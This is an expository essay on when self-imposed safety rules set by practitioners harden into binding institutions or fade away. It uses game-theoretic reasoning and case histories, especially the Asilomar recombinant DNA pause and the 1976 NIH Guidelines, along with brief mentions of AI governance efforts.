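# When Safety Norms Set by Practitioners Became Binding Rules, and When They Faded

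## What counts as a practitioners' safety norm, and when has it become an institution?

A practitioners' safety norm is a safety rule that the people who do a kind of work propose and adopt for themselves, before any legislature or regulator requires it. Mechanical engineers wrote such rules for steam boilers before the First World War, molecular biologists for gene splicing in the 1970s, and anaesthetists for the monitoring of patients in the 1980s. AI researchers and companies have written several of their own since 2017. A few of the older rules are now binding, even on people who don't know who wrote them. Others lasted only a year or two, or still exist in writing but are mostly not followed.

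Most scholars define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, apply that definition to states, but it fits a profession just as well. They distinguish a norm, which is a single standard, from an institution, which is a fairly stable collection of related rules and practices. "Do not put this toxin gene into a bacterium" is a norm, whereas a system of biosafety committees, containment levels and grant conditions is an institution.

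### Where the boundary runs

Loke (2021), in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, defines self-governance as private actors coordinating on issues with no obvious link to profit, with minimal government involvement. The condition about government is too strict for most of the history, and Loke's survey concluded that "pure" self-governance is a mistaken idea because private actors, standards bodies and governments continually influence one another. It is safer to identify practitioners' norms by their origin, meaning who proposed the rule and who followed it first.

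Lobbyists try to shape the rules a government makes for an industry, whereas practitioners who set a norm limit what they themselves may do. The two can be hard to tell apart. Maurer, in *Self-Governance in Science*, remarks that if the trucking industry had asked for the kind of regulation biologists requested after their 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, journalists would have accused it of trying to capture the regulator. Private rules can also be elaborate and have nothing to do with safety. In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, whose members made 60 per cent of the quality women's clothing sold in the United States, refused to supply retailers it considered unethical. The guild audited shops and held trials and appeals. At least 12,000 retailers went along, more than half of them protesting coercion, until the Supreme Court struck the scheme down. The guild was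 protecting its members' designs, and so their income. A safety norm protects people outside the trade and normally requires those who set it to give something up, as the biologists did when they put off experiments they wanted to do.

"Soft law" includes more than practitioners' norms. It means any programme that creates substantial expectations which a government cannot directly enforce. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant's *How soft law is used in AI governance*, published by Brookings, reports 634 such programmes for AI from 2001 to 2019, 36 per cent of them created by the public sector. A ministry's voluntary guideline, for example, is soft law but not a practitioners' norm, because practitioners did not originate it.

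General ethical principles are harder to exclude, since practitioners do write them. Finnemore and Sikkink borrow the political scientist James Fearon's formula for a social norm, which is that good people do, or do not do, X in situations A, B and C. Many principles specify neither an act nor a situation. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram 2023) describes an AI example of a set of general principles and one of a specific norm. A 2017 conference, also at Asilomar, produced 23 principles for beneficial AI. From 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work. A reviewer can easily check whether a paper has such a statement, but it is much less clear what would count as breaking a principle, or who would notice.

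### How a norm hardens

Hardening is the process by which a voluntary rule comes to bind people who would rather not follow it. The rule can take six forms along the way.

1. A shared understanding. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper on plutonium that might have helped Germany. They had no document, only an agreement between colleagues.
2. A written code. In 2003 leading journals endorsed, in a joint statement, the review of manuscripts for "dual use" material, meaning findings that could also help someone do harm. National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018) lists it among the scientific community's own measures.
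3. A technical standard. American fire insurers drafted detailed fire codes and hired inspectors, and out of this work grew Underwriters Laboratories, a private body that tests products. A general worry about fire became something a product could pass or fail.
4. A condition of funding or insurance. Every institution that takes money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for recombinant DNA research must follow the NIH Guidelines, and so must its researchers NIH does not fund.
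5. A licence. Britain's Medical Research Council and its Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists jointly set up a voluntary licensing authority for in vitro fertilisation, as a minister told Parliament in Hansard (1985).
6. A statute. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 put a legal authority in place of the voluntary one. The Act allows research on a human embryo only before the primitive streak forms, usually at about fourteen days, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*.

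The British fourteen-day limit is a borderline case. It came from a government-appointed committee, but professional bodies applied it before Parliament made it law.

Few norms pass through all six forms, and some skip straight from a code to a law. A statute can also make a private body's technical standard compulsory by naming it, which lawyers call adoption by reference. Between code and law, much of the enforcement comes from gatekeepers, meaning the funders, journals, insurers, customers and licensing boards whose approval practitioners need. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* gives the example of stem cell researchers, who must show that they keep to agreed standards to publish in any of the top journals.

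Finnemore and Sikkink argue that writing a rule down and putting an organisation in charge of it settles what counts as a violation and lets supporters coordinate their disapproval. They do not think this is strictly necessary. Women's suffrage spread quickly between countries after about 1930, including in regions where no international body promoted it. They also stress that many new norms never win enough adopters to spread at all.

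A norm can take a more official form without becoming stricter. After companies that make synthetic DNA had agreed on standards for screening their orders, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued its own document, which Loke found weaker than either of the industry's two standards.

### Three tests of durability

A durable norm outlasts its founders, binds people who would rather defect, and still changes what they do.

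Survival is the easiest of these to check. In April 2024, NIH was still amending the rules that followed the biologists' 1975 meeting at Asilomar. The amendment dealt with organisms with gene drives (genetic changes built to spread through a population). The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) tells researchers that compliance is mandatory. But survival alone proves little, because a rule can remain in place out of inertia.

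People who dislike a rule but obey it anyway are evidence that it binds. If only its supporters follow a norm, free riders can benefit from the supporters' restraint without restricting their own work. A rule may also bind only some practitioners. The NIH Guidelines bind a reluctant scientist at a university that takes NIH money, but as a condition of funding they don't apply to a company that takes none.

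Whether a rule changes conduct is the hardest thing to establish, because it requires knowing what people would have done without the rule. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore separate the existence of a norm from behaviour. In the 1990s the United States kept using land mines in South Korea but felt obliged to explain why. Its explanations are evidence that a norm against mines existed, even though the norm had not changed American policy there. Thoroughly successful norms present the opposite difficulty. People take them for granted and don't argue about them, so historians find little evidence of them.

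A norm can change behaviour without lasting long. The physicists' secrecy about fission changed what they published, and Maurer thinks the missing American results were much of the reason German scientists took a harder route. But the secrecy lasted only a few years as a voluntary arrangement. Its reported success and short life are one reason to treat fading as a loss of effect on behaviour, whether or not anyone withdraws the norm's text.

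### Capture, erosion and relaxation on the evidence

Capture is the use of a safety rule, or of the body that makes it, to serve the interests of those it governs. People allege it far more often than they prove it. Writing about government agencies in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) say a charge of capture should rest on three things: an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. It is not enough that an industry benefits from a rule. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. It is weak if the rule still does more good than having no rule, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping or wholly replacing the rule.

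Their standard is awkward to apply to practitioners' norms. Practitioners both make the rule and are bound by it from the start, so there may be no earlier, less self-interested policy to measure a shift against. The founders' original text is often the best baseline available, and it may already have been self-serving.

Erosion is the weakening of a rule because following it became burdensome, with no new evidence that the risk is smaller. It resembles what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms make regulation less strict than would best serve the public interest. Unlike corrosive capture, erosion doesn't require anyone to intend it. For example, a hospital team skips a check on a busy night, the patient is fine, and after some months the shortcut is routine.

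Evidence-based relaxation is the loosening of a rule because new evidence shows the risk is smaller than people feared. It looks like erosion because in both cases a rule gets looser, and the people who found it burdensome welcome the change and say the danger was overstated. The two also occur together, since the people a rule burdens are the most eager to look for evidence against it. A clean safety record does not prove that the risk was small, because the rule may be the reason for the record.

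To tell whether a norm eroded or was relaxed because of evidence, it helps to ask whether the evidence came before the decision, whether it persuaded people with nothing to gain, and whether the change went only as far as the evidence supported. Some changes fit neither category. For example, when NIH proposed in 2018 to end its separate review of human gene therapy protocols, it said the review duplicated other federal oversight.

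### The cases

The years below are those in which practitioners put the rule forward.

| Field | Year | Originators | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steam boilers | 1914 | American Society of Mechanical Engineers | Law in most US states |
| Nuclear fission research | 1939–40 | Leo Szilard and other physicists | Gave way to state secrecy |
| Recombinant DNA | 1974–75 | Paul Berg and other molecular biologists | Condition of US federal funding |
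| Nuclear power | 1979 | US electric utilities | Industry inspection body still at work |
| Chemicals | 1985 | Canadian chemical producers | Programme survives, effect in dispute |
| Anaesthesia | 1986 | Anaesthetists at Harvard's teaching hospitals | National professional standard |
| Dual-use biology papers | 2003 | Journal editors | Limited effect |
| Synthetic DNA orders | 2009 | DNA synthesis companies | Weaker government guidance followed |
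| AI principles | 2017 | Researchers at the second Asilomar conference | Remained voluntary |
| AI conference papers | 2020 | NeurIPS organisers | A checklist took over |
| Frontier AI models | 2023 | AI companies | Still changing in December 2026 |

### What a handful of cases can show

Loke's survey gives a good idea of how thin the record is. During a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, Loke looked for past efforts that resembled AI development and found 20 leads through web searches, the literature and colleagues. Loke spent one or two hours on each and scored it 5, 3 or 1 on three criteria: whether private actors led it, whether it dealt with harm to third parties, and whether it concerned a technology. Private leadership and technology counted double. Seven efforts looked somewhat similar to AI, but Loke dropped one, the making of the US Air Commerce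 Act, for lack of information. The most successful of the remaining six were the physicists' secrecy and the Asilomar conference of 1975. Loke thinks the number is small mainly because powerful technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses are rare, and because governments developed many of them.

Loke thought five factors made such efforts more likely. The danger was already vivid, often because of a recent event. Government looked ready to step in if practitioners did nothing. The field was small, as in synthetic DNA, where four companies held 80 per cent of the market. Gatekeepers such as journals or large customers supported the effort, and so did at least a few eminent scientists.

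These hypotheses are sensible, and Loke offers them with considerable doubt. But Loke asks what makes self-governance more likely to occur, and the sample includes only efforts that did occur. It compares efforts that worked with efforts that failed. The failures include one in nanotechnology, where the danger seemed remote, and one in synthetic biology, where gatekeepers gave no support. This comparison can help explain why norms succeed, but not why practitioners in most fields never try to set them.

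Six cases are also too few to isolate a cause. Five factors, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and six cases can cover at most six of them. In Loke's most successful cases, all or nearly all the factors were present together, so the sample gives no way to separate the effect of a small field from that of a worried government. The cases are not independent of one another either. Several come from biotechnology, and the organisers of the 2017 AI conference set out to emulate the biologists.

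Failed norms are also harder to find. People remember Asilomar because it worked, or at least because it produced rules. An understanding among a dozen laboratory heads that broke down within a year leaves no proceedings and attracts no historians. Loke used only sources where someone had already thought a case worth mentioning, and suspects that the search missed fields where self-governance developed gradually. If the forgotten failures also occurred in small fields and had famous backers, those features explain much less than they appear to.

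One remedy is to count every programme, as Gutierrez and Marchant tried to do for AI. About 30 per cent of the 634 programmes they counted publicly mention some means of enforcement or implementation. That is a much weaker record than the famous cases suggest, but the count covers only what documents say and doesn't measure conduct. Another remedy is to follow the order of events within a single case. A jump in compliance when an insurer or funder attaches a condition is better evidence about the condition's effect than any tally of successes.

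A few cases can also refute a general claim, even when they cannot establish one. The physicists' secrecy, for example, counts against the claim that practitioners restrain themselves only under threat of regulation. Loke found no such threat behind it, and Maurer records that when physicists asked the US War Department to impose censorship, it refused and told them to do it themselves.

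## Why would competitors keep a safety rule that no one forces on them?

The physicists who kept quiet about fission competed for credit but not for customers, and they shared a fear of Germany. Companies that compete for customers face a free-rider problem, which makes a voluntary rule harder to keep. Each company pays for its own precautions, but much of the benefit goes to the whole industry, because an accident at one firm can frighten customers away from all of them and make regulation more likely. A company does best if its rivals are careful and it saves the money. If every company reasons like this, none takes the precautions, and all are worse off than if everyone had.

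### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, ten firms can each choose whether to follow a safety rule. A firm that follows it loses 5 but gives all ten firms, itself included, a benefit of 1 each. If all ten follow the rule, each receives 10 and loses 5, for a net gain of 5. If one firm breaks the rule while the other nine follow it, that firm receives 9 and loses nothing, which leaves it 4 better off than if it had followed.

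That difference stays at 4 however many other firms follow the rule, because a follower spends 5 and gets back only 1 from its own effort. Recruiting more followers therefore doesn't remove the incentive to defect, but a penalty can if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds 4. If inspectors catch one defector in four, the fine must be above 16.

Suppose the firms set the expected penalty at 5. A firm that breaks the rule is now left with 4, while one that follows it still gains 5, so a firm does better by following it. Then a rival appears that the rule doesn't cover, perhaps in another country. It has no safety costs, so it undercuts the firms that follow the rule and takes 2 in business from each.

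| What one firm gains if the other nine follow | It follows | It defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 5 | 9 |
| Expected penalty of 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Expected penalty of 5, and one rival outside the rule | 3 | 4 |

All ten firms have the same gains and losses, so breaking the rule becomes more profitable for every one of them. They would still be better off keeping the rule, since each firm gains 3 if all follow it and nothing if all abandon it. To make following the rule more profitable again, the firms would need an expected penalty above 6, which means a fine above 24 at the same rate of detection. A voluntary association may be unable to charge that much, because its members can resign, which limits the penalty to roughly what membership is worth to them.

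The example assumes that each firm decides alone, decides once, and cares only about money. Game theorists predict no cooperation under those assumptions. If the same firms meet repeatedly, the theory allows anything from no cooperation to full cooperation. Real people cooperate more than the theory predicts for one-off decisions. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation water, notes in a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009) that subjects in one-off experiments contribute on average 40 to 60 per cent of what would be best for the group. The main theories of self-regulation differ mostly in which of the three assumptions they drop.

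### Customers who can ruin a supplier

In *The New Self-Governance*, Maurer (2017) keeps the assumption that firms care about money and argues that losing a large buyer is a big enough penalty to make suppliers follow safety rules. The argument draws on six cases: tuna, other fisheries, lumber, coffee, food processing and synthetic DNA. A supplier with high fixed costs and thin profit margins needs steady orders to survive. If a large buyer takes its business elsewhere, the change is a nuisance for the buyer, but the supplier may go out of business. Large buyers can therefore dictate safety terms just as they dictate prices.

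A standard can become universal even if some buyers don't insist on it. For example, each supplier in a market might need 30 per cent of all orders to cover its fixed costs. Once buyers with more than 70 per cent of the orders insist on a standard, the remaining buyers can't keep even one low-standard supplier in business. Maurer says the threshold in real markets depends on how they are structured.

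Tuna is the clearest case. In the 1980s newspapers reported that tuna fishermen were killing dolphins, and StarKist, the world's largest processor, announced that it would buy only tuna caught by a dolphin-safe standard. Two competitors adopted the same policy almost immediately. Together the three firms had 84 per cent of American canned tuna sales and nearly half the world market. Suppliers applied the standard to everything because that was cheaper than keeping separate facilities for other customers. Dolphin deaths from fishing fell from 80,000 a year to 3,000 by 2007. The US government also backed the standard with diplomacy and legislation. Maurer thinks this mattered little, because the industry doesn't seem to have changed its practice after the World Trade Organization ruled against the American law in 2012. That is fair evidence that the practice no longer depends on government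 support, but weaker evidence that it never did.

The same theory explains why some standards fell short. Home Depot's promise to favour certified timber led other home improvement chains to do the same, but housebuilding is a more competitive trade, and builders kept buying the cheapest wood from small landowners. Large coffee companies helped write a standard for growers, then bought only about a fifth of the coffee that met it. Maurer thought the standard might disappear if growers stopped investing in it.

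Cheating is a problem even for a popular standard. Maurer relies on a model by the economist Shapiro, in which enforcement works only if someone discovers cheating immediately, or if honest firms earn a premium worth more over time than the expected gain from cheating. Firms that regulate themselves to avoid government regulation have a reason to look compliant but little reason to catch one another. A large buyer does have a reason to check its suppliers, because it loses market share when their cheating becomes public.

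In The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* (2014), Maurer wrote that industry self-governance seems to work only with big customers, high fixed costs and thin margins. This looks too strong, because American nuclear utilities have no dominant buyer, yet their inspection body has been running since 1979.

### The good opinion of peers

Finnemore and Sikkink drop the assumption that only money counts. They describe three stages in the development of a norm. It emerges when a few committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade others to adopt it. After a tipping point it cascades, as more people adopt it because they want to be seen as legitimate, fit in, and think well of themselves. Finally, people internalise it and follow it out of habit. In the worked example, peers' contempt would be a penalty, and if avoiding it is worth more than 4 to each firm,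 no one needs to fine them.

Their evidence comes from states, where a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third have adopted it. Twenty countries gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did in the next twenty years. Sixty states supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines in May 1997, and 124 supported the treaty by December. Which states join also matters. France and Britain made land mines, so their support counted for more than that of a country with no land mines. The norm spread even though the United States stayed out.

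The theory's threshold of a third would be three or four of the ten firms in the worked example. With four followers and no penalty, each receives 4 and pays 5, and a follower gains more than it pays only when there are at least six. Finnemore and Sikkink would therefore expect a norm to take off while it is still costing its followers money, whereas on a purely economic account it should collapse. One could test this by checking whether the early followers were losing business when adoption sped up.

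There are two reasons to be careful about applying the theory to companies. First, Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will, and a threshold that scholars can find only afterwards doesn't explain much. Second, a company that ignores a safety rule can take customers from those that follow it, which isn't a risk for states that give up their land mines. The theory probably fits professions better. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that professional training teaches people what to value as well as what to do, and a doctor who has absorbed a rule in training will often follow it when no one is watching.

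Gunningham and Rees, in a 1997 article on industry self-regulation, argue that an industry can have what they call an industrial morality. They criticize economists for looking at individual behaviour and neglecting groups, and mainstream regulatory theorists for dismissing self-regulation too early. They also discuss outside pressure and the roles of the state and third parties. They claim only that self-regulation can be effective in some contexts, which is easy to accept but leaves open what those contexts have in common.

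### Users who police one another

Ostrom tried to answer that for shared natural resources. After reading many cases of arrangements that had lasted, some of them for centuries, and of others that had failed, Ostrom could find no specific rule that the successes shared. What they shared was more general, and Ostrom set it out in 1990 as eight design principles:

- clear boundaries around the resource and its users
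- costs in proportion to benefits
- a say for most users in changing the rules
- monitors who are users or answer to them
- penalties that start small and increase
- quick and cheap ways to settle disputes
- a government that lets users organise
- for large resources, several layers of organisation

The small first penalties puzzled Ostrom, who had studied police work for 15 years and knew the economics of crime. The worked example requires a fine above 16, but in many of Ostrom's cases the first penalty was too small to affect anyone's calculation of whether to break the rule. Ostrom explains that people will follow a burdensome rule as long as they believe most others do. A token penalty shows the offender that someone noticed, and it reassures everyone else that they aren't obeying a rule that others break undetected.

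In the worked example, a fine of 20 with a 25 per cent chance of detection deters cheating exactly as well as a fine of 10 with a 50 per cent chance. But if Ostrom is right, the second should work better, because more people see cheats being caught. A good test would be an industry that increased its inspections and lowered its fines to keep the expected penalty the same.

Ostrom's account of outsiders agrees with the worked example. Users who restrain themselves lose out when outsiders exploit the resource. Morrow and Hull proposed rewording Ostrom's principle about boundaries to say that users must be able to defend the resource against outsiders. A rival beyond the reach of a safety rule is an outsider of this kind.

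The principles have held up fairly well. Michael Cox coded 33 studies of them and found 24 moderately or highly supportive, four neutral and five negative. But these were studies of forests, pastures, irrigation systems and fisheries. Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, asks how far the principles apply to global resources and to the risks of new technologies. Unlike global resources, local ones usually have at most a few thousand users, who share a culture, suffer from their own overuse, and can learn from mistakes because the resource grows back.

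The most important difference for safety is who gets hurt. If the harm falls mostly on outsiders, the firms get little of the benefit of being careful. Suppose each firm that followed the rule in the worked example gave each of the ten firms a benefit of only 0.4, and the rest went to the public. Even if all ten followed it, each would gain 4 and lose 5. The firms would have no common interest in the rule, and policing one another would not create one.

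Stern concludes that boundaries make little sense for global resources but that most of the other principles still apply, though they are harder to put into practice. Stern also adds principles, including investing in science and planning how to change the institution as knowledge changes.

### The threat of the state

Many public policy scholars hold that an industry regulates itself properly only when a government credibly threatens to step in, a threat they call the shadow of hierarchy. This threat is a natural answer to the problem of harm to outsiders, since a government can make the industry pay for harm it would otherwise ignore.

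This theory doesn't fully explain why individual firms comply, because a threat of legislation usually applies to a whole industry, and one firm's good behaviour does little to reduce it. Suppose the threat doubles what each follower is worth to each of the ten firms, from 1 to 2. Each firm then gains 15 if all follow the rule, but a lone defector gains 18. The industry has more reason to want the rule, but each firm still benefits from breaking it. The threat has to fall on individual defectors, or the industry needs some other way to discipline them.

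A threat of legislation can also backfire. Meyer (2012), in *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied an attempt to agree on a standard freight container for Europe. By May 1997, without any such threat, a committee made up largely of firms that combined road and rail transport had reached a preliminary agreement on two designs. In 2003 the European Commission tried to help by proposing to recognise the designs officially and hinting at further laws to make companies use them. The industry found the threat credible, but the process then began to fail. Meyer argues that the threat opened a technical process to political conflict. This makes sense, since shipping companies could ignore a voluntary standard that suited their competitors but had to fight one that might become compulsory.

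This is only one case, it concerns compatibility more than safety, and the Commission never made clear what it would do, so the case can't show that threats are useless. Like the physicists' secrecy, it is evidence against the claim that self-regulation can't begin without a threat. It is also evidence against the claim that a credible threat is enough.

Governments can also weaken a private rule by setting a lower standard. Maurer reports that after the US government issued guidelines on synthetic DNA in 2009, many executives argued that their companies were already doing more than the government wanted, and the industry's talks on further standards essentially stopped.

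A UK Government review of the evidence on self-regulation discusses the threat of state action among other features, but finds it difficult to generalise. As in Loke's cases, most of the schemes relied on all or most of these features at once.

### Six conditions that could turn out to be wrong

These theories suggest six conditions under which a practitioners' norm should last. Ostrom warns against confusing what gets a group to organise with what keeps its rules going. A visible hazard and a small field probably matter most at the start, and the other four later.

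It would be evidence against the six conditions being necessary if a norm lasted without one of them, and against their being sufficient together if a norm faded despite having all six. In both cases, the conditions have to be judged by what people knew before the outcome. Otherwise it is too easy to conclude that a hazard must have been visible because the rule survived.

1. A visible hazard. People can picture the harm and trace it to a cause. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research that norms against bodily harm to innocent people spread best when the chain from cause to effect is short. Evidence against this condition would be a lasting rule about a remote or speculative danger, or a notorious disaster that produced no lasting rule. One awkward case is already known. The political scientist Richard Price argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons, yet they attracted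 a unique prohibition.

2. Few actors, or full coverage. Either the field is small enough for its members to watch one another, or the rule reaches everyone who could take business from those who follow it. A norm that lasted in a crowded field, with serious competitors outside it, would count against this. So would a norm that collapsed among a handful of firms with no outside rival.

3. Checkable compliance. Someone other than the practitioner can find out fairly quickly whether the practitioner followed the rule. If people kept to a rule for decades when nobody could check, the condition would be wrong, and the idea that professionals internalise norms would gain support. Showing this would be difficult, because a researcher would also need some way to check.

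4. A gatekeeper with sanctions. It can refuse its approval to practitioners who break the rule. The condition would look doubtful if compliance was already high before the gatekeeper acted, or stayed high after it stopped enforcing the rule. If token penalties did as well as the threat of exclusion, Ostrom's explanation would be better than Maurer's.

5. A backstop, meaning an outside authority able to impose something worse if self-regulation fails. This is the most doubtful of the six, given the container case and the physicists. It would be weaker still if firms went on complying after a threat of legislation had plainly disappeared. If compliance fell soon afterwards, that would be good evidence in its favour.

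6. A procedure for revision. Practitioners can change the rule in an orderly way as they learn more, so that they don't have to choose between obeying an outdated rule and ignoring it. A rule that stayed the same for decades and still governed conduct in a changing field would count against this condition. So would a series of orderly revisions that each loosened the rule without new evidence, because the procedure would then be a means of erosion. The UK review gives some reason to expect this. It found that involving the regulated in the design of a scheme brings in expertise and encourages them to take part, but that giving them too much influence may lower the standard.

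## How did biologists' pause on recombinant DNA become binding rules?

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. They typically splice a gene into a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the gene every time it divides. The biologists who developed the technique in the early 1970s began to restrict it before it had hurt anyone and before Congress had considered any bill on it. Two of the six conditions, a visible hazard and a backstop, were therefore mostly missing at the start.

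The biologists' fears centred on *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium most laboratories used, because other strains of it live in the human gut. With the wrong genes, it might cause cancer, make a toxin or resist antibiotics. Most biologists believed that the laboratory strain, K-12, could no longer survive outside the laboratory, but some still worried that it would pass its new genes to hardier strains before it died (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Many of the people splicing genes were biochemists with little training in handling germs. Donald Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes laboratories where researchers sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. He became director of NIH in 1975 and did more than any other official to shape the eventual rules.

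### The pause

The first alarm was over a proposal to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into bacteria. Yi (2025) traces it to December 1970, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, began work on the virus. When she described her plan at a course in the summer of 1971, Robert Pollack, one of the instructors, telephoned Berg to object. Berg asked other colleagues what they thought, then put off the part of the experiment that involved bacteria, and nobody completed it.

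Two years later gene splicing had become much easier. In June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small scientific meeting in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) described an enzyme that cut DNA so that the ends of different pieces would stick together. The organisers, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, found half an hour on the last morning to discuss the dangers. Those still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. Only a slim majority of the participants favoured publishing the request, which *Science* printed in September.

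The Academy turned to Berg, and his committee's letter appeared in three journals in July 1974. Its eleven signatories asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards or found a way to contain them. One kind would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they didn't already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. For experiments with other animal DNA, the signatories asked only for careful thought. They also called for an international meeting early in 1975 and asked the director of NIH, their main funder, to appoint an advisory committee that would write guidelines.

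In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan reports no known violation of the pause. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum in which he pledged to stop experiments he had already begun. Britain's Medical Research Council in effect banned the experiments on the list. A company that sold enzymes to Singer's laboratory enclosed a notice forbidding their use in those experiments.

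This record probably reflects more than goodwill. In the same years Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, shared potentially dangerous hybrid viruses with outside researchers who signed an agreement about them, and Fredrickson reports that a number of them broke it. Researchers could break Lewis's agreement unnoticed, but anyone who did one of the deferred gene-splicing experiments would have gained little unless they published it, which would have exposed them. The pause also lasted only seven months.

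### Asilomar and the first rules

By Peterson's count, 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and four lawyers met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out wider social questions, but the scientists still disagreed sharply. A working group on plasmids wanted to divide experiments into six classes and ban the most dangerous class. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, called for an end to the pause without such restrictions. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that the recommendations would become legislation.

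Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested ranking experiments by risk and requiring stricter precautions for the riskier ones. People could then argue about how to rank an experiment instead of whether the whole field should stop. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, argued for using bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that safety would depend less on people avoiding mistakes.

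On the third evening a panel of lawyers spoke. One of them, Roger Dworkin, explained how courts might hold the scientists liable for an accident, and said that the Secretary of Labor might end up with the final say over their laboratories. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the next day the participants approved it by a show of hands, with four or five against, including Watson and Lederberg. Stanley Cohen, who had developed gene splicing with Boyer, protested that he could not support wording he hadn't seen. The statement ended the pause for most experiments but kept it for a few, such as those using genes for toxins.

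NIH had created its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in October 1974. The committee first met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Practitioners' norms rarely become binding so quickly. But the statement was short and general, and the committee needed most of a year to turn it into a detailed code.

The committee's draft of summer 1975 was looser than what the scientists had agreed at Asilomar. Berg and others objected, 48 biologists at a workshop signed a letter of protest, and the committee tightened the rules in December. Most of the pressure came from within the profession, which is good evidence that many biologists wanted real restrictions.

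Fredrickson then insisted on a public hearing, although the law did not require one for guidelines. He recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that many people resented the decision, but that he saw no other way to ease the tension and prepare for the criticism he expected. After the February 1976 hearing, NIH mainly added administrative detail to the Guidelines, which it issued on 23 June 1976.

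### How the 1976 Guidelines worked

NIH banned some experiments and gave every other type two ratings, one for the laboratory and one for the organism. Laboratory ratings began with "P," for physical containment, and organism ratings with "EK," for *E. coli* K-12. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describe the levels.

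| Level | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| P1 | The ordinary good practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for some procedures, and care not to create aerosols |
| P3 | A laboratory kept at low pressure, so that air flows in and not out |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that researchers reach into through glove ports, with airlocks and showers on leaving |
| EK1 | Standard K-12 with specified plasmids or viruses |
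| EK2 | K-12 weakened so that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 organism whose safety researchers have confirmed by feeding it to animals |

Physical and biological containment backed each other up. Biologists could weaken the bacteria by making them dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature, or sensitive to sunlight and bile. If a technician spilled ten billion bacteria rated EK2, about 100 would be expected to survive, so labs still needed walls and air filters.

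Each university had a biosafety committee to oversee its laboratories, and most already had similar committees for other hazards. The scientists had not wanted these committees to second-guess their experiments, so NIH kept the power to interpret the rules and approve changes to projects. This work soon overwhelmed its small office. NIH also failed to include a procedure for revising the Guidelines, and they barely changed until it loosened them at the end of 1978.

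In January 1977, a researcher who wanted to copy the rat insulin gene in *E. coli* could do so under the right precautions, because insulin is a hormone and not a toxin. The precautions depended on the source of the DNA. The scientists at Asilomar had put uncharacterised DNA from warm-blooded animals in the moderate-risk category, because mammalian DNA seemed more likely to contain something that could infect people. For that category they wanted gloves, safety cabinets, a low-pressure laboratory and a weakened host and plasmid, which roughly corresponds to P3 and EK2 in the 1976 Guidelines.

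The researcher then had to choose a plasmid that the NIH director had certified. In January 1977 only two were certified for mammalian DNA, pSC101 and pCR1, and a recommendation from the RAC was not enough to add a third. The university also had to have a memorandum of agreement on file with NIH, and the project head had to supervise safety and report any problem in writing to both NIH and the university's committee.

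### What made the rules bind

NIH had no legal power to regulate anyone. Government lawyers warned that it could not make "rules" in the legal sense, so it issued guidelines, in which most of the verbs were "should". But NIH funded the great majority of recombinant DNA research and could withhold support from anyone who ignored the Guidelines. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, notes that they at first bound only NIH-supported work, but that the other federal agencies funding such research soon adopted them too. University biologists who disliked the Guidelines then had few other places to apply for a grant.

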